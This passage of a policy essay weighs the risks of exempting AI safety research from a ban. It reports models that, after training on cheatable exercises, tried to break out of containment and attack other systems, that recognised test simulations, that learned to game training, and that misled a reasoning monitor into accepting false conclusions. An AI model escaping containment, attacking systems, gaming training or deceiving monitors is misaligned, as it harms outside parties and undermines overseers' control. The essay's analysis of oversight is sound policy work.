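One way to prevent harm is to simulate everything outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that did this and was otherwise much like the deception study. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which it could get a high score by cheating. In later tests, the model tried to break out of its enclosure and attack other systems. A second AI model wrote all of those systems' responses, so the attacks never reached anything real.

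The drawback of a simulation is that the model may recognise it. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The safest experiments may therefore be the least informative about how a model behaves in the real world, and researchers will have legitimate reasons to ask for more realism. A regulator could require them to begin in a full simulation and justify each real connection they want to add. AISI now requires its own teams to justify internet access.

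Opponents of exemptions can fairly say that careful organisations, doing work meant to make AI safer, attacked strangers by mistake. But Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, and a regulator can demand and check that isolation. At current capability levels, the incidents are a better argument for strict conditions than for refusing to exempt safety tests. That could change with stronger models. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on alert people, not on a technical barrier.

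### Safety work that turns into something else

A project can also drift from safety research into capability research without any single step breaking a rule. Suppose the deception researchers find that their model lies clumsily. They improve its planning to make the deception more realistic, and then they give it better tools and a longer memory. Each change helps the study but also makes the model more capable. Tests used to measure what a model can do can also be used to train it. If a hard task is scored automatically, a developer can use the scores as rewards to teach the model to do it.

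There is little direct evidence of exempted projects drifting from their original purpose. The nearest examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which moved from alignment research into commercial chatbots, and Japan's whaling programme, whose official aims remained scientific long after its catches had stopped matching them.

Regular reviews may miss drift if they compare each year's work only with the previous year's. If capability research replaces a tenth of the remaining safety work each year, no single report looks alarming, but after five years only 59 percent of the original safety work is left. The regulator should compare the project with its first application and require a new application if the two no longer match.

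Forethought suggests placing supervisors inside companies that train large models outside an international project, and testing the models' capabilities at regular intervals during training. The same measures would suit an exempt laboratory. For example, if the deception model scored above a set threshold on a test of AI research, training would stop until the regulator had approved a new plan.

Forethought expects companies to have little reason to cheat, because they could still make large profits from permitted AI. An exempt laboratory that isn't allowed to sell anything has no such profits to lose, so the regulator would have to rely more on inspection.

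### Retraining a permitted model

Even if a laboratory keeps to its plan, someone else may take its model and train it further until it can do something the ban prohibits. This extra training, known as fine-tuning, usually takes far less compute than building the model did. Forethought concedes that such fine-tuning may be too difficult to prevent.

The drug company might try to protect its model by removing information about poisons from the training data. AISI tested this kind of filtering on protein models that anyone can download, and found it effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Someone who has the missing data may be able to restore the dangerous knowledge by training the model further on that data.

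A badly written compute limit would make it easy to retrain an exempted model for another use. The final drug model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose someone can convert it with a thousandth of that, or 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the law counted only the new training, this would fall below the approval threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It would take about four days on 16 H100s, the most the treaty allows outside a monitored facility. The law should also count the original model's training compute, so that retraining a large model counts as a large project.

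That rule would not stop a criminal who already has the file. The drug company could instead keep the model on its own computers and let chemists send it questions, but the chemists could not then adapt it to their own work. If the company wanted to release the model for download, the regulator could first pay specialists to try to convert it with a fixed budget. A failed attempt would be only modest evidence of safety, because other people may have more money or better data.

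### Papers, people and stolen files

Spillover can happen through publication, even if nobody takes the model. A paper on how to detect deception may also explain how the researchers trained a model that deceives so well. The regulator could let the laboratory publish the detection method and keep the training method confidential, but that would make the result harder for other scientists to check. Someone may also be able to rebuild a tool from a description of it. AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, securing a model achieves little once a detailed paper about it is public.

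Employees who leave also take knowledge with them. A laboratory that replaces a fifth of its 50 employees each year will have 50 former employees after five years. The laboratory can limit what each person learns, since someone who tests the model for deception may not need to know how it was trained. It can also make staff wait before they join another AI developer. Neither measure removes what staff already know, but an exempt laboratory's staff list would help inspectors keep track of people able to do banned research.

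Model weights are the easiest thing to steal completely, but their size makes them one of the easier things to guard. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file. Copying it over a connection limited to 10 kilobytes a second would take more than five months. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from copying the file to a portable drive, so the laboratory also has to restrict who can access it.

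In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. A university laboratory with an exemption could not spare that many people, and might have to run its experiments in someone else's secure facility. Anthropic also now has to consider that one of its own models might break out of its systems, so the laboratory would have to guard against theft by a model as well as by people.

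### Who controls the exempt projects?

An exemption can concentrate power. A ban that stops everyone doesn't extend anyone's lead, but if it lets a few people work on powerful models, somebody has to choose them, and they can move further ahead while their competitors stand still. Their laboratory may give its owners more power the better it keeps its secrets. Carlsmith worries that many forms of international restraint concentrate power and centralise AI development, especially if they leave room for safety research and for approving new systems, a drawback of the policy he prefers, since he wants to allow both.

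Forethought explains that a small lead could become decisive because, once AI can fully automate AI research, progress may speed up so much that no one can catch whoever gets there first. Carlsmith also doubts whether the world should create an authority strong enough to enforce restraint everywhere, since it might come to resemble a world government even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI. He still supports preparing to restrain AI, but thinks these other dangers could sometimes outweigh the benefit.

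One response is shared oversight, as in the MAGIC proposal, where member states would jointly support a single project. This helps only if the project can't shut the overseers out. Companies can shut out AISI, for example. It has no legal power to make them share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Shared oversight can also leave power with a small group of governments instead of one, which would do little to reassure countries outside the group.

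Another reply is to exempt several projects with different owners, so that none has a monopoly. But each project adds another chance of an accident or theft. Publishing results would also spread the benefits, including to people who are breaking the ban. Measures that disperse power therefore tend to increase spillover.

Forethought suggests letting other companies buy shares in the joint project. This would partly avoid this conflict because they would benefit from the project's success, but sharing in the profits would not in itself give them control over it.

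The danger depends mostly on what the exempt project is allowed to build. A team that examines existing models gains little power over anyone, but a consortium with the only licence to develop advanced AI could gain a great deal. Capping the capability of exempt models and restricting their use to the approved research would therefore reduce the danger more than appointing a diverse board of directors. The cap is least reliable when the government that enforces it also owns the project. In that case, foreign inspectors would be worth the delays they cause.

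### Conditions and monitoring

An exemption's conditions are enforceable only if an inspector can check whether they are met. The permit for the deception study might allow one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a named facility, list the 30 people who may use the model, and require the regulator to read each paper before publication. It would also forbid the laboratory from selling access to the model or training a successor.

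Anthropic has already imposed conditions of this kind on the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, they must run cybersecurity tests in an isolated environment with no internet access, and check the isolation before each evaluation. Before testing, they ask the model to look for a way out, under close supervision. They also confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and run a monitor that can end the test. But these conditions are a private company's requests, and losing access to Anthropic's models is a much lighter penalty than a government could impose.

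Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's recorded reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's conclusion that the targets were simulated. A monitor that can be misled by the model's reasoning is not an independent safeguard.

At least one monitor should therefore ignore the model's explanations. AISI discovered its incident because general security software detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, which happened in January, until August.

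Warnings help only if people act on them. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training exercises, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer. A regulator could require exempt laboratories to send it every dismissed warning, and then check a sample.

### Expiry dates and suspensions

A condition that was sensible at first can become dangerous as models improve. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". An expiry date would have forced someone to reconsider. An exemption should lapse after a fixed period, or sooner if the laboratory wants to use a more capable model, because the old safety case may not apply to the new model.

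The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also argues for repeated authorisation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. A regulator that approved the project only once, at the start, would have missed it. If renewals are required and the regulator is slow, honest researchers may have to stop in the middle of an experiment. To avoid this, the regulator could let an exemption continue while it considers a renewal application that arrived on time, unless there has been an incident.

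Suspension has been tried, but only voluntarily. AISI stopped its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and committed to three changes before resuming: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had made these changes and could resume most testing at the start of October, about two months after the incident. American pathogen researchers had to wait about sixteen months. AISI's wait was much shorter partly because it knew from the start what it had to fix. Anthropic also paused its tests and some of its riskier training, and resumed most of the work in stages.

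In both cases, the organisation that had the accident decided when it was safe to start again. An exempt laboratory should not have that power, and the permit could specify in advance what will stop the work and what will let it resume:

| Event | Immediate response | Before work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts on an outside system without permission | Stop all similar experiments | Outside reviewers establish the cause and test the repair |
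| The model passes a capability limit | Stop training, but allow isolated tests | The regulator approves a new safety case |
| Someone may have copied the weights | Cut the facility's connections | Investigators find out what left and how |
| Inspectors find undeclared training | Stop the whole project | The laboratory accounts for all its compute and reapplies |
| Managers hid an incident | End the exemption | The exemption does not resume |

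The penalty for hiding an accident has to be much worse than the penalty for having one. Anthropic and AISI voluntarily published reports of their incidents, but neither risked losing a legal exemption. If a laboratory expects any report to end its project, its staff will be tempted to call an attack a harmless technical fault.

### When an exemption is withdrawn

If an exempted project goes wrong, the regulator should seal a copy of the model in a secure facility, let investigators use it there, and destroy it when they have finished. Investigators may still need the model, even though destroying it at once seems safest. Järviniemi and colleagues could test why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person only because they could run the same model again. Other copies are harder to deal with, because inspectors can watch the laboratory delete a file but can't prove that nobody kept another. Recording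 every copy from the first day of training would make a missing one easier to notice.

If an exempt model crosses a limit by accident, a regulator could order the project to go back to an earlier version, which may be enough. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, so it discarded three days of work, changed the exercises and resumed from a point before the problem. After such a rollback, the staff would still know how they had crossed the limit.

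When a laboratory breaks the rules of its exemption, the regulator should decide which of its findings to release, because nobody can take them back once people have read them. A method of detecting deception is still useful, so the regulator should release it after checking whether it would also help people build stronger models. Methods of building stronger models should stay sealed, and the laboratory should not be able to use or sell them. Otherwise, a company could decide that a valuable discovery was worth losing its exemption.

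If the drug company loses its exemption because of poor security, patients may already be taking a medicine that its model helped to design. Losing the exemption doesn't make the medicine more dangerous, so trials and sales can continue under the ordinary rules for drugs. If doctors still need the model's predictions to set doses, a secure facility could run it for that purpose alone, without further training, until they have another method.
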